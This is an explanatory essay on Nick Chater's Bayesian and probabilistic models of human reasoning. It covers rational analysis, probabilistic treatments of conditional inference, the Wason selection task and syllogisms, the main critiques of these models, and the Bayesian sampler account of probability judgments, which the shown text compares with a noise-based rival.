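# Nick Chater's Bayesian and probabilistic models of cognition, and their relation to machine learning

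## The claim that the mind reasons by probability

Nick Chater is a British cognitive scientist and professor at Warwick Business School who won the 2023 Rumelhart Prize, one of the main awards in his field. Since the early 1990s he has argued that human thought is best understood as reasoning under uncertainty, and that probability theory describes it better than logic does. He first developed this argument with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, and later with many others.

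The claim covers far more than deliberate argument. *Bayesian models of cognition* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2010) treats uncertainty as the basic problem the mind faces across a wide range of tasks, including recognizing visual scenes. Many arrangements of objects could cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone never determines what is there. Similarly, when a listener catches half a sentence, the evidence fits several hypotheses, and the listener has to decide how strongly to believe each one.

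Oaksford and Chater contrast their probabilistic view with what they call the logicist conception of the mind, the older view that people reason by logic. A logical inference holds because of its form. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. Jean Piaget considered the mastery of formal logic the highest stage of child development, and some of the first artificial intelligence programs were theorem provers. Peter Wason then tested Piaget's account on adults and found them systematically illogical on some tasks. Most theorists still held that people reason by logic, and attributed the errors to a failure either to retrieve rules of proof or to imagine and check possible situations.

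Oaksford and Chater drew a different conclusion, and their 1991 paper *Against logicist cognitive science* is the earliest statement of it in Chater's list of *Online Publications*. They argued that everyday inference rarely has the certainty that logic demands. For example, someone whose car will not start concludes that the battery is flat, then drops the idea on noticing that the headlights are bright. In standard logic, adding a premise can never remove a conclusion that already followed, whereas in probability theory new evidence can lower the probability of a belief as well as raise it.

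### Probability as degree of belief

In *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, Oaksford and Chater (2009) use "probability" in the subjective, or Bayesian, sense, to mean how strongly a person believes something. School mathematics usually presents probability as a fact about objects, such as a fair coin's 1/8 chance of landing heads three times running. In the Bayesian sense, two people can give different probabilities to the same event without either being wrong, because they may know different things. Bayesian theory constrains how one person's beliefs fit together and how they should change when evidence arrives.

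Bayes' rule governs the change. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is seen. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(d) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis under consideration and adding the results. P(h | d), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is seen.

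Suppose a woman wakes to find the pavement wet and wonders whether it rained. In her town it rains on one night in five, so her prior for rain is 0.2. The pavement is wet nine times in ten after rain, and one time in ten after a dry night, because street cleaners sometimes come by. The probability of rain and a wet pavement is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a dry night and a wet pavement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Her posterior for rain is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. She then sees that the roof of a parked car is wet too, which she would expect 95% of the time after rain but only 5% of the time after a visit from the cleaners. With 0.69 as her new prior, the same calculation gives a posterior of about 0.98.

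The claim is that her confidence changes roughly in line with this calculation, although nobody looking out of a bedroom window works it out. Her confidence rises a good deal when she sees the pavement, and comes close to certainty when she sees the car roof.

A prior has more influence the more firmly a person holds it. Griffiths and Yuille (2006), in *Technical Introduction*, consider a coin that lands heads ten times in a row. A reasoner who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely should put the chance of another head at 11/12. A reasoner whose prior has the weight of 1,000 earlier heads and 1,000 earlier tails should put it at 1,011/2,012, or about 0.5025. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same ten tosses, so their answers differ only because of inductive bias, which is whatever, apart from the data, makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another.

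The rule also penalises over-elaborate hypotheses without needing a special provision to do so. Griffiths and Yuille compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the looser hypothesis that it could have any bias at all. For a sequence of six heads and four tails, any probability of heads from just above 0.5 to about 0.69 fits better than a fair coin does. But the looser hypothesis also allows every other probability, and those fit worse. Its average fit over the whole range is lower than the fair coin's, so with equal priors their formula favours the fair coin by a little over two to one.

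There is evidence that people have usable priors about ordinary life. In 2006 Tom Griffiths and Josh Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities from partial information, such as the final takings of a film or the baking time of a cake, and compared the answers with real-world statistics. The best way to extrapolate depends on the shape of a quantity's distribution, which varies from one kind of quantity to another, and people's predictions largely reflected these differences.

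### Rational analysis and its two caveats

A match of that kind does not show what is going on in the head. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which a scientist can explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what counts as a solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical medium that carries out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can solve the same addition by different procedures in different materials. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, defend starting at the computational level, with the function of a mental ability, and working down towards mechanism.

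The psychologist John Anderson turned this starting point into a working method around 1990 and called it rational analysis. It explains behaviour by working out the best solution to the problem that the mind faces in its environment. Oaksford and Chater set it out in six steps:

1. State exactly what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
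3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computation.
4. Work out the best behaviour under those conditions, using probability theory, logic or decision theory.
5. Check the predicted behaviour against the data.
6. Revise the analysis and repeat.

Anderson's work on memory follows these steps. The goal is to have information ready when it is needed. To model the environment, he and Lael Schooler (1991) counted how often words recurred in sources such as newspaper headlines. The longer a word had gone without appearing, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this decline followed much the same curve as human forgetting. Forgetting then looks less like a defect and more like a sensible way to favor the information most likely to be needed next.

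The method changes what counts as an error in reasoning, because a person who fails a logic puzzle may be solving a different problem well. Some philosophers and psychologists have used human intuition to judge formal theories, others have used formal theories to judge human performance, and still others have divided the mind into two reasoning systems. Oaksford and Chater instead treat the formal theory as one part of an explanation. Step 4 permits logic as well as probability, so the choice between them depends on which analysis better predicts what people do.

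Oaksford and Chater argue that general facts about the environment matter a great deal to reasoning, so step 2 applies even though rules of reasoning are supposed to hold for any subject matter. For example, most everyday categories apply to only a small share of things, which affects what evidence is worth looking for.

They attach two caveats to the approach, and much of the later dispute concerns them. A rational analysis does not describe mental processes, because it specifies neither the representations nor the algorithms that people use, and very different algorithms could yield the same behaviour. A Bayesian model can therefore predict how people respond even if nobody multiplies priors by likelihoods, consciously or otherwise. Oaksford and Chater regard this as a strength, since the explanation holds whatever psychologists later discover about mechanism. But it also means that evidence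 about mechanism can do little to refute the analysis. It is also hard to see how a brain could carry out the exact calculation when there are many hypotheses, which is why Chater and others went on to study approximation by sampling.

The other caveat is that a rational analysis does not predict skill at numerical probability problems. Generations of students have found probability hard, and Oaksford and Chater think this is consistent with their claim. They point out that early visual processing in the retina may perform elaborate mathematical operations on an image, but nobody expects this to help people pass an exam on those operations. The machinery for probabilistic reasoning may not accept problems stated in words and numbers. Their theory concerns mostly qualitative reasoning, in which people become more or less confident without attaching a number.

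This caveat is a response to experiments on explicit judgements of probability. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often judge by the evidence in front of them and neglect how common each possibility was to begin with, which amounts to leaving out the prior. If the Bayesian claim were about explicit judgements, these results would count heavily against it. The caveat applies the claim instead to tasks such as sorting objects into categories or judging whether one thing causes another. That is fair only if the models succeed at those tasks, and it leaves the errors in explicit judgement unexplained.

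Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, points out that Bayesian theory began as an account of how people should reason and that cognitive scientists now use it to describe how minds actually work. Rational analysis connects the two uses, but only to the extent that evolution, learning or practice has brought people close to the best solution. Researchers have to show this separately for each ability.

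### From reasoning tasks to a general framework

Oaksford and Chater's book *Bayesian Rationality* (2007) applied the method where logic had looked strongest. Its first four chapters make the general case for probability over logic. The next three treat the standard experiments on "if … then" inferences, Wason's selection task and syllogisms as problems of uncertainty, and the eighth considers the implications. Oaksford and Chater aimed to reinterpret forty years of findings, along with the conclusion drawn from them that people are poor reasoners.

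While that book was in press, Chater, Tenenbaum and the vision scientist Alan Yuille edited a special issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* with a broader aim. In their introductory paper, *Probabilistic models of cognition: Conceptual foundations* (2006), they argued that progress in mathematics and computer science had greatly extended probabilistic models, which could now cover structured objects such as graphs and grammars. This was relevant to an old dispute in cognitive science. Researchers who thought the mind needs structured representations, such as grammatical rules, tended to assume that much of the structure was innate, while those who stressed learning tended to do without it. If a grammar or a causal diagram can itself be a hypothesis with a prior and a posterior, a learner can acquire structure from data.

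In the primer that Griffiths and Yuille wrote for the issue, a friend claims psychic powers and offers to prove it by making a coin land heads. The example involves four yes-or-no questions: whether the coin lands heads, whether the friend can also levitate a pencil, whether the friend is psychic, and whether the coin has two heads. A complete table of beliefs about every combination of answers takes 15 independent numbers, and with eight questions it would take 255. A graph that records only direct influences takes eight numbers for the four questions. It has arrows from psychic powers to both the coin's landing and the pencil, and from a two-headed coin to the coin's landing. The graph also produces a familiar pattern of thought, in which seeing the coin land heads makes both explanations more likely, but then finding a second head on the other side removes most of the reason to believe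 in psychic powers.

Grammars benefit from probability in a similar way. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, and a grammar without probabilities allows both without ranking them. If each rule has a probability, one reading can be more probable than the other. Chater and the linguist Christopher Manning surveyed such models of language in the same issue.

The textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024) collects this work in 22 chapters. The first seven cover the tools: Bayesian inference, graphical models, approximation methods, and the step from beliefs to actions. The other fifteen cover a wide range of topics, including how people infer one another's goals, the intuitive physics of everyday objects, language, children's development, neural networks, and making good use of limited mental resources. No chapter title mentions the selection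 task or the syllogism. The table of contents suggests that the field's main focus has moved from how adults handle stated premises to how minds build models of the world and learn from little data.

Much of the second part concerns where priors come from. In a hierarchical model, the learner also has beliefs about what kinds of hypothesis tend to be true, and these too change with experience. A child who has learned that objects with the same name usually have the same shape can learn a new name from a single example. The learner can pick up the general lesson before most of the particular ones, because every example bears on it. This does not fully explain where priors come from, because the modeller often still has to supply the range of hypotheses at the highest level, as the online reader's guide *Notes on the Bayesian Models of Cognition* points out. The guide also cites a concession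 in the opening chapter that the Bayesian approach by itself may not be falsifiable. It is better treated as a method for generating falsifiable theories, for instance by pairing a Bayesian model with a specific procedure for approximating it.

In the book's eighteenth chapter, *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum note that the many classes of probabilistic model do not reduce to one another. For example, a grammar cannot be written as a graphical model, or vice versa. They find this proliferation worrying for anyone who wants a small set of principles. As a remedy, they propose probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make some choices at random. Each run produces one way the world might be, and reasoning from evidence means finding what holds across the runs that agree with the evidence.

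## Reasoning tasks recast as problems of uncertainty

Everyday conclusions such as the one about the flat battery are open to revision, and Oaksford and Chater argue that the same is true of inferences that look purely logical. For example, if you put 50p in the drinks machine, you will get a Coke; you have put in 50p; so you will get a Coke. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens and count it as valid. But a power cut, an empty machine or a jammed coin would undo the conclusion. A defender of logic can say that the "if" statement was false because it had exceptions. But almost every "if" statement outside mathematics has exceptions, so this defence makes nearly all of them false, and a logical argument from false premises establishes nothing.

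*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published this argument in 2009 with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. Some commentators defended logic. The linguists Nicholas Allott and Hiroyuki Uchida argued that people who hear that John has broken his leg stop believing "if the weather is fine, John runs a mile", and that the inference from that sentence remains valid. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen pointed to newer, "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a conclusion may no longer follow once a premise is added.

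Oaksford and Chater replied that these logics struggle when two arguments conflict. Suppose that John goes to the park if it is sunny, and today it is sunny, but the police arrested him at dawn. Both arguments rest on rules that usually hold, and the form of the sentences doesn't show which conclusion to accept. A reasoner has to know that an arrest is much stronger evidence about John's day than sunshine is. Probability theory can handle such differences in strength, which is a good reason to include degrees of belief in a theory of reasoning. To test whether people's answers in the laboratory also follow probabilities, Oaksford and Chater built models of three standard tasks.

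### Conditional inference

In the first model, "if p then q" means that P(q | p), the probability of q given p, is high. To judge "if it is sunny in Wimbledon, John plays tennis", a person supposes that it is sunny, adjusts other beliefs to fit, and sees how likely tennis now seems. In 2003, separate experimental studies by Jonathan Evans and colleagues and by Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm found that people do judge the probability of such sentences this way. Oaksford and Chater do not explain the mental steps, since that would require solving the frame problem of how to work out which beliefs a new fact should change.

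Psychologists have studied four inferences from such a rule. The rule alone gives a probability only for modus ponens. For the other three, a person also needs a rough idea of how common p and q are. Suppose it is sunny on half of all days, so P(p) = 0.5, that John plays on 60% of days, so P(q) = 0.6, and that he plays on 90% of sunny days, so P(q | p) = 0.9. Out of 100 days, he plays on 45 of the 50 sunny ones and 15 of the 50 others.

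| Inference | Premise added to the rule | Conclusion | Valid in logic? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It is sunny | John is playing | Yes | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Modus tollens | John is not playing | It is not sunny | Yes | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Affirming the consequent | John is playing | It is sunny | No | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| Denying the antecedent | It is not sunny | John is not playing | No | 35/50 = 0.70 |

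A meta-analysis by Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken (2003) found that people accept modus ponens most often, then modus tollens, then affirming the consequent, then denying the antecedent. The decline is gradual, whereas people who followed logic would accept the first two inferences and reject the other two. The probabilities in the table fall in the same order as the acceptance rates.

The model predicts the sizes of the gaps less well. It puts modus tollens almost level with modus ponens, whereas people accept modus tollens much less often. To account for this, Oaksford and Chater propose that the added premise can lower belief in the rule itself. For example, given the rule "if I turn the key, the car starts", somebody who says that the car did not start this morning has presumably tried to start it, so the remark suggests an exception to the rule rather than that the key was not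 turned. Merely seeing a parked car suggests no such exception. If hearing that John is not playing lowered P(q | p) from 0.9 to 0.7, modus tollens would drop from 0.875 to about 0.63, while modus ponens would stay at 0.90. Oaksford and Chater make similar adjustments for the two fallacies, and the revised model fits the data better.

Stenning and van Lambalgen objected that such shifts in belief are not Bayesian. Their example comes from an experiment by Ruth Byrne (1989). Participants were told that if a student has an essay to write, she studies late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone concluded that she studies late in the library. When Byrne added "if the library is open, she studies late in the library", about half withdrew the conclusion. On the probabilistic account, the extra sentence lowers P(q | p) by bringing a possible exception to mind. But if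 people had given a closed library zero probability, Bayes' rule could not raise it. If they had given it a small probability, they must also already hold probabilities for every other possible exception, which is a lot to store. Oaksford and Chater replied that a Bayesian analysis of the premises alone indeed cannot explain the result, but that people also draw on what they know about the world and about why speakers say things. This is plausible, but it leaves much of the explanation to a theory of conversation that the model does not contain.

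The account's explanation of negation is better supported. People accept the last three inferences more readily when the conclusion contains "not", which looks like a bias. Oaksford and Chater explain it by the rarity assumption, that most properties we talk about apply to only a few things. Few birds are white, so "this bird is not white" is likely to be true before any reasoning begins, and a conclusion with a high prior tends to have a high posterior. Oaksford, Chater and Joanne Larkin (2000) tested this by dropping the negations and varying how common p and q were, and the results closely resembled the supposed bias.

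Oberauer, who accepts much of the general approach, said of the model that fitting four acceptance rates with three adjustable numbers "is no convincing accomplishment". Most research has examined the four inferences separately, as Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird point out in *Meta-analysis on conditional reasoning*. A harder test is to predict which of the sixteen possible combinations of inferences each person accepts. When Oberauer ran this test on seven models in 2006, Oaksford and Chater's did worst. Oaksford and Chater answered that their revised model may fit his data better, and that they had fitted 32 data points from the 2000 experiment with nine adjustable numbers.

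Oberauer's own experiments, which varied the probabilities, had also failed to find the predicted effects. He attributed the difference between his results and those of Oaksford and colleagues to the instructions. He had asked people whether a conclusion followed with logical necessity, while they had asked only whether one could draw it. If he is right, people can set probabilities aside when the question is plainly about validity, and the model describes how they reason otherwise.

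### Wason's selection task

In Peter Wason's task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only an A paired with some other number could break the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. In a version with a rule about vowels and even numbers, only five of Wason's first 128 students made the logical choice, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. The equivalents of A and 2 were chosen by 46%, and 33% chose A alone. Psychologists took this as a failure to look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong.

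*From is to ought, and back* describes the classical analysis as applying the rule only to the four cards on the table. Oaksford and Chater think people treat the cards as a sample from a larger set, because we rarely use "if" to describe just four objects. They grant that A and 7 would be right if the rule covered only the four cards. In his commentary, Evans called the wider reading a misreading of the instructions.

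On the wider reading, turning a card is a small experiment, and the model scores each card by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that an observation is expected to bring. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Take the rule "if a bird is a swan, it is white", with P(p) = 0.2 for swans and P(q) = 0.3 for white birds. The person compares two hypotheses and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5:

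- The dependence hypothesis is that the rule broadly holds, so P(q | p) = 0.9.
- The independence hypothesis is that being a swan makes no difference to colour, so P(q | p) = P(q) = 0.3.

If the person's probability for dependence is x, the uncertainty is −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 1 bit at the start. If she turns the swan card, she expects white with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. White would raise her belief in dependence to 0.75 and leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Any other colour would lower her belief to 0.125 and leave 0.54 bits. On average, 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.70 bits remain, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. The same steps give the expected gain for each of the other cards.

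| Card | Chance of each result, with belief in dependence afterwards | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Swan (p) | White 0.60 → 0.75; not white 0.40 → 0.125 | 0.30 |
| White (q) | Swan 0.40 → 0.75; not a swan 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Not white (not-q) | Swan 0.11 → 0.125; not a swan 0.89 → 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Not a swan (not-p) | White 0.225 → 0.33; not white 0.775 → 0.55 | 0.02 |

The two most useful cards are the ones that people most often choose. Finding a swan on the back of the "not white" card would be very informative, but it is too unlikely for the card to be worth turning over. Oaksford and Chater give a more extreme example, the rule that anyone bitten by a vampire bat develops pointed teeth. It makes sense to ask people with pointed teeth whether a bat has bitten them, but little sense to ask everybody else. When Oaksford and Chater fixed P(q | p) at 0.9 and fitted the other two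 values to the experimental data, they got 0.22 for P(p) and 0.27 for P(q), low enough for both p and q to count as rare.

But these values do not suit the model of conditional inference. With the bird values, the model puts modus tollens at 0.97, above modus ponens at 0.90, and denying the antecedent at 0.85, above affirming the consequent at 0.60. Both orders are the wrong way round. The repair described earlier could bring modus tollens below 0.90 if P(q | p) fell below 0.65, but no value of P(q | p) would put affirming the consequent above denying the antecedent. So both models can fit only if people assume that p and q are rare in one task and common in the other. That is possible, since the materials and questions differ, but rarity then looks less like a general fact about the environment and more like a setting that the modeller chooses.

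The strongest evidence for the model therefore comes from experiments that vary how common things are. If P(q) rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in the bird example, the "not white" card provides about 0.03 bits and the "white" card only about 0.003. Oaksford, Chater and colleagues tested this reversal in 1997 with a "reduced array" version of the task, in which people could pick up to 15 q cards and 15 not-q cards, one at a time. As predicted, people chose more not-q cards and fewer q cards when q was common.

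Hiroshi Yama (2001) tested the information gain model against a simpler explanation, that people pick the cards named in the rule. His rules were about blood types, and he told participants that Rh-negative blood is rare. For a rule ending "then not Rh-positive", the simpler explanation predicts that people will pick the Rh-positive card, whereas the information gain model predicts the rare Rh-negative one. Yama's results mostly agreed with the information gain model.

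Other experiments found no effect of probability, including several by Oberauer and colleagues in 1999 and 2004. Oaksford and Chater blamed weak manipulations and procedural problems. Oaksford and Moyra Wakefield (2003) used Oberauer's 1999 materials but let people see how often each kind of card turned up as they did the task, and they found the effect. This suggests that people respond more to frequencies they have experienced than to those they have read about.

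The usefulness of evidence can also be measured in other ways. In 2005 Jonathan Nelson compared several measures on a related task in which they ranked the evidence differently. People's choices correlated at 0.78 with information gain and at −0.22 with diagnosticity, which scores evidence by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. But in his 2009 commentary Nelson reported newer experiments in which people learned the probabilities from experience. The great majority then chose the test most likely to lead to a correct guess rather than the one with the highest information gain.

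People choose different cards when the rule is about how people ought to behave. Given "if you enter the country, you must have a cholera inoculation", most people check those who are entering and those without an inoculation, which is the logical pattern. Oaksford and Chater point out that no observation could refute such a rule, since people ought to be inoculated whether or not they are, so the task is to catch offenders. Their model therefore replaces information gain with expected utility. Finding an offender has a positive value, every other result wastes effort, and only the two cards most people choose can reveal an offender. The model fits the results well, but it means using two different calculations for what looks like one task.

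The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers admired the selection model and knew of none that did better, but he questioned how it applies to a single person. If every card reduces uncertainty at least a little, he asked, why does a participant turn only one or two cards and not all four? Oaksford and Chater replied that the task itself suggests to people that they should select some cards and leave others. This explains why people don't turn all four, but not which combination a given person will choose, because the model predicts only how often each card should be chosen across a group.

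Later work examined the same weakness. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises a meta-analysis of 228 experiments by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird, who found that people's choices of cards depend on one another. In their theory, intuition leads people to pick cards that match the rule, and deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples. They concluded that the data rule out all but one of fifteen later theories, including optimal data selection, Oaksford and Chater's model. The remaining theory was an "inference-guessing" account by Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues.

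That verdict is disputed. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) includes a published critique along with their response. The critics argued that some of the effects used to eliminate theories do not distinguish between them. They added that Ragni and colleagues' own model often fails to fit the data and is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter settings give the same predictions. So the meta-analysis has not settled which theory is right, but optimal data selection was not built to explain which cards people select together.

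### Syllogisms

Syllogisms combine two statements about groups, such as "all P are Q" and "some Q are R". Their difficulty varies widely: in the five experiments that Chater and Oaksford analysed in 1999, 92% of people drew the right conclusion from one valid syllogism and only 16% from another. Unlike the other two models, their probability heuristics model includes a proposed mental procedure as well as a rational analysis.

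The analysis treats each statement as a claim about conditional probability. "All P are Q" means that P(Q | P) is 1, "no P are Q" that it is 0, and "some P are Q" that it is above 0. "Most" means a little below 1, and "few" a little above 0. A conclusion is valid in the probabilistic sense if the premises put its conditional probability in the range its quantifier requires, assuming that the conclusion's terms, P and R, are related only through Q, the term the premises share. For example, if all cellists are musicians and most musicians can read a score, it does not follow logically that most cellists can, because cellists might be the exceptions. It does follow if being a cellist makes no difference to a musician's chance of reading a score. In Chater and Oaksford's experiments, 70% of people drew the conclusion "most" from premises of this form.

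Chater and Oaksford propose that people use shortcuts instead of working all this out. The main one, the min-heuristic, is to give the conclusion the same quantifier as the less informative premise. A statement is informative if it was unlikely to be true, and rarity matters here again. Two categories picked at random probably do not overlap, so "no toupees are tables" is not very informative, and "some toupees are not tables" is even less so. The order from most to least informative is all, most, few, some, no, some-not. Given "all surgeons are graduates" and "some cyclists are not graduates", the min-heuristic yields a "some … not" conclusion, and a second heuristic determines the order of the terms, giving "some cyclists are not surgeons".

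Of the 69 syllogisms with a probabilistically valid conclusion, the min-heuristic finds that conclusion in 54. It picks a conclusion that is too strong in 14 others and too weak in the remaining one. The heuristics also predict people's answers about as well for "most" and "few" as for the traditional quantifiers. As of 2009, no other theory of reasoning had covered syllogisms with these words, so this result went beyond fitting old data.

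The advantage is less clear on the traditional syllogisms. The psychologist Graeme Halford noted that the model explains about as much of the variation as two rivals, mental models theory and his own measure of complexity. He also found it odd that the model expects people to be more confident in a conclusion when the more informative premise is very informative, meaning it was unlikely to be true. Oaksford and Chater answered that more information should support stronger conclusions. In *Theories of the Syllogism*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) compared twelve theories with the results of six studies and judged all of them inadequate, including mental models theory, of which Johnson-Laird is the main author.

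### Can a norm explain behaviour?

The philosophers David Danks and Frederick Eberhardt doubted the whole method. They argued that showing behaviour to be optimal does not explain it. Someone might do the best thing for unrelated reasons, so an explanation has to show that the behaviour arose or persisted, through evolution or learning, partly because it was advantageous. They added that a good match between a Bayesian model and people's responses is weaker evidence than it appears, because for almost any evidence and any pattern of responses, some prior would make the responses Bayesian. They also questioned whether Bayesian reasoning is the correct standard, since the usual proofs that it is rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as a reasoner who knows every logical truth.

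Oaksford and Chater defended their use of probability theory as the standard on practical grounds. They use it as other scientists do, and judge it by its results. They also said that rational analysis describes what behaviour is for, not what causes it. Aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing even though no bird calculates airflow. Principles of probability cannot cause thoughts, just as arithmetic cannot cause a calculator to show a number.

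The comparison with wings supports Danks and Eberhardt's argument as much as it supports Oaksford and Chater's. Aerodynamics explains the wing because natural selection favoured birds that flew well, and Danks and Eberhardt want the same kind of history for reasoning. As a substitute, they accepted evidence that people's answers change as predicted when an experimenter changes the probabilities, because this makes it more plausible that the norm helped shape how people reason. They thought the existing experiments of this kind gave only limited support, because several competing models had similar claims to be rational and researchers still disagreed about which fitted best.

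## Probability judgments from a few mental samples

Even when a Bayesian model matches what people do, a brain could seldom do the full calculation, because computing P(d) in Bayes' rule requires adding up a term for every hypothesis. If each hypothesis is a set of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, there are more than a billion hypotheses, and every further question doubles the number. People's explicit judgments of probability also contradict one another. For example, people often rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Oaksford and Chater set such judgments aside in their account of reasoning, but Chater later tried to explain them with Adam Sanborn and Jian-Qiao Zhu, starting from how much computation Bayes' rule can require.

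Critics had already asked for an account of mechanism. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that much Bayesian research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared it with behaviourism, which had also left out mental processes. They complained that modellers rarely measured the environments they made assumptions about, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. They also objected that modellers built strong assumptions into their hypotheses and approximation methods without making clear which were claims about the mind.

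Chater and five co-authors replied in the same journal that nobody held the position being criticized, and that Bayesian researchers already studied algorithms and representations and compared models. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, agree that the criticism misdescribes the field. But they add that researchers use rules of thumb to get from the problem the mind solves to a mechanism, so different teams may arrive at conflicting explanations. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the quality of the mechanisms researchers propose.

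The main proposal from Chater's group is that the brain judges probabilities by sampling. In *Bayesian brains without probabilities* (2016), Sanborn and Chater argued that the brain brings particular cases to mind, likelier ones more often, without representing probabilities or calculating with them. For example, someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick may remember earlier throws or imagine new ones, and judge her chances by how many succeed.

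This idea can explain some familiar errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", although every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, so a mental sample contains too many of them. Sampling also explains why people who learn that one of two responses is correct 70% of the time tend to choose it on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. They would do this if they drew one sample on each trial and followed it.

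### The Bayesian sampler

A person who has drawn a few samples could report the proportion of successes, but with so few samples the answer is often extreme. Someone who remembered only one throw, a successful one, would judge success certain. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be practically sure of coming within 0.02 of the right value.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people treat the sample as evidence about an unknown probability x and combine it with a prior. The prior is proportional to x^(b−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), where b is its strength. When b is 1, all values of x are equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of S hits in N samples is proportional to x^S × (1 − x)^(N−S). Multiplying the two gives a posterior of the same form as the prior, with b + S in place of the first b and b + N − S in place of the second.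 Its mean is the person's estimate:

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

The prior works like b extra hits and b extra misses. With b = 1, a single successful throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If the true probability is p, the average number of hits in N samples is Np, so the average estimate is (Np + b) / (N + 2b). With N = 10 and b = 1, people will on average judge a true probability of 0.9 to be 10/12, or 0.83, and a true probability of 0.1 to be 0.17. This matches the common finding that people avoid the ends of the scale when they estimate probabilities.

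As b approaches 0, the estimate approaches the raw proportion. Zhu and colleagues fitted the prior to data on how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", and on the numbers people attach to them. The best fit was b = 0.27. With ten samples, this prior would shift the estimate of a true probability of 0.9 only to 0.88.

The model also predicts which judgments will conflict. Suppose a person's underlying beliefs about the weather are consistent, and she draws ten new samples for each question, with b = 1.

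| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Rainy | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Cold or rainy | 0.80 | 0.750 |

Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero. With A for cold and B for rainy, the average judgments give 0.500 + 0.583 − 0.333 − 0.750, which is zero. It also requires P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A) to equal zero, but here the judgments give 0.333 + 0.250 − 0.500, or 1/12. The prior adds b / (N + 2b), here 1/12, to every judgment, and these additions cancel only when an expression has as many plus terms as minus terms. The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts, who devised these tests, found this pattern in people's judgments, with expressions that have two more plus terms than minus terms differing from zero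 by about twice as much as expressions that have one more.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate "A and B" as more probable than A. To explain why this is so common, the model needs the further assumption that people check fewer imagined cases when judging "A and B". They may do so because checking a case for two properties takes longer than checking it for one. Suppose A has probability 0.10 and "A and B" has probability 0.08. Ten samples give an average judgment of 0.17 for A, but four samples give 0.22 for "A and B", because the prior has more influence when the sample is smaller. For likely events, the smaller sample instead lowers the judgment of the conjunction further. This fits evidence that the fallacy is common for some pairs of events and rare for others.

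The assumption also explains why people's estimates for conjunctions vary more. It is harder to reconcile with experiments in which people choose the more likely of the two statements. People commit the fallacy more often in these experiments, although they could easily use one set of samples for both statements. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and that they draw more samples when they have to give a number.

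### A rival explanation based on noise

Costello and Watts explain the same errors without a prior. In their probability theory plus noise model, people report the raw proportion but miscount each remembered case with probability d. The average judgment is then (1 − 2d)p + d. If d = b / (N + 2b), this equals the Bayesian sampler's average exactly, so ten samples with b = 1 give the same average as a miscounting rate of 1/12. Costello and Watts explain the conjunction fallacy by assuming more noise for conjunctions. The two models thus give the same averages for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, though the Bayesian sampler treats the shift away from p as a sensible correction and Costello and Watts treat it as a fault in memory.

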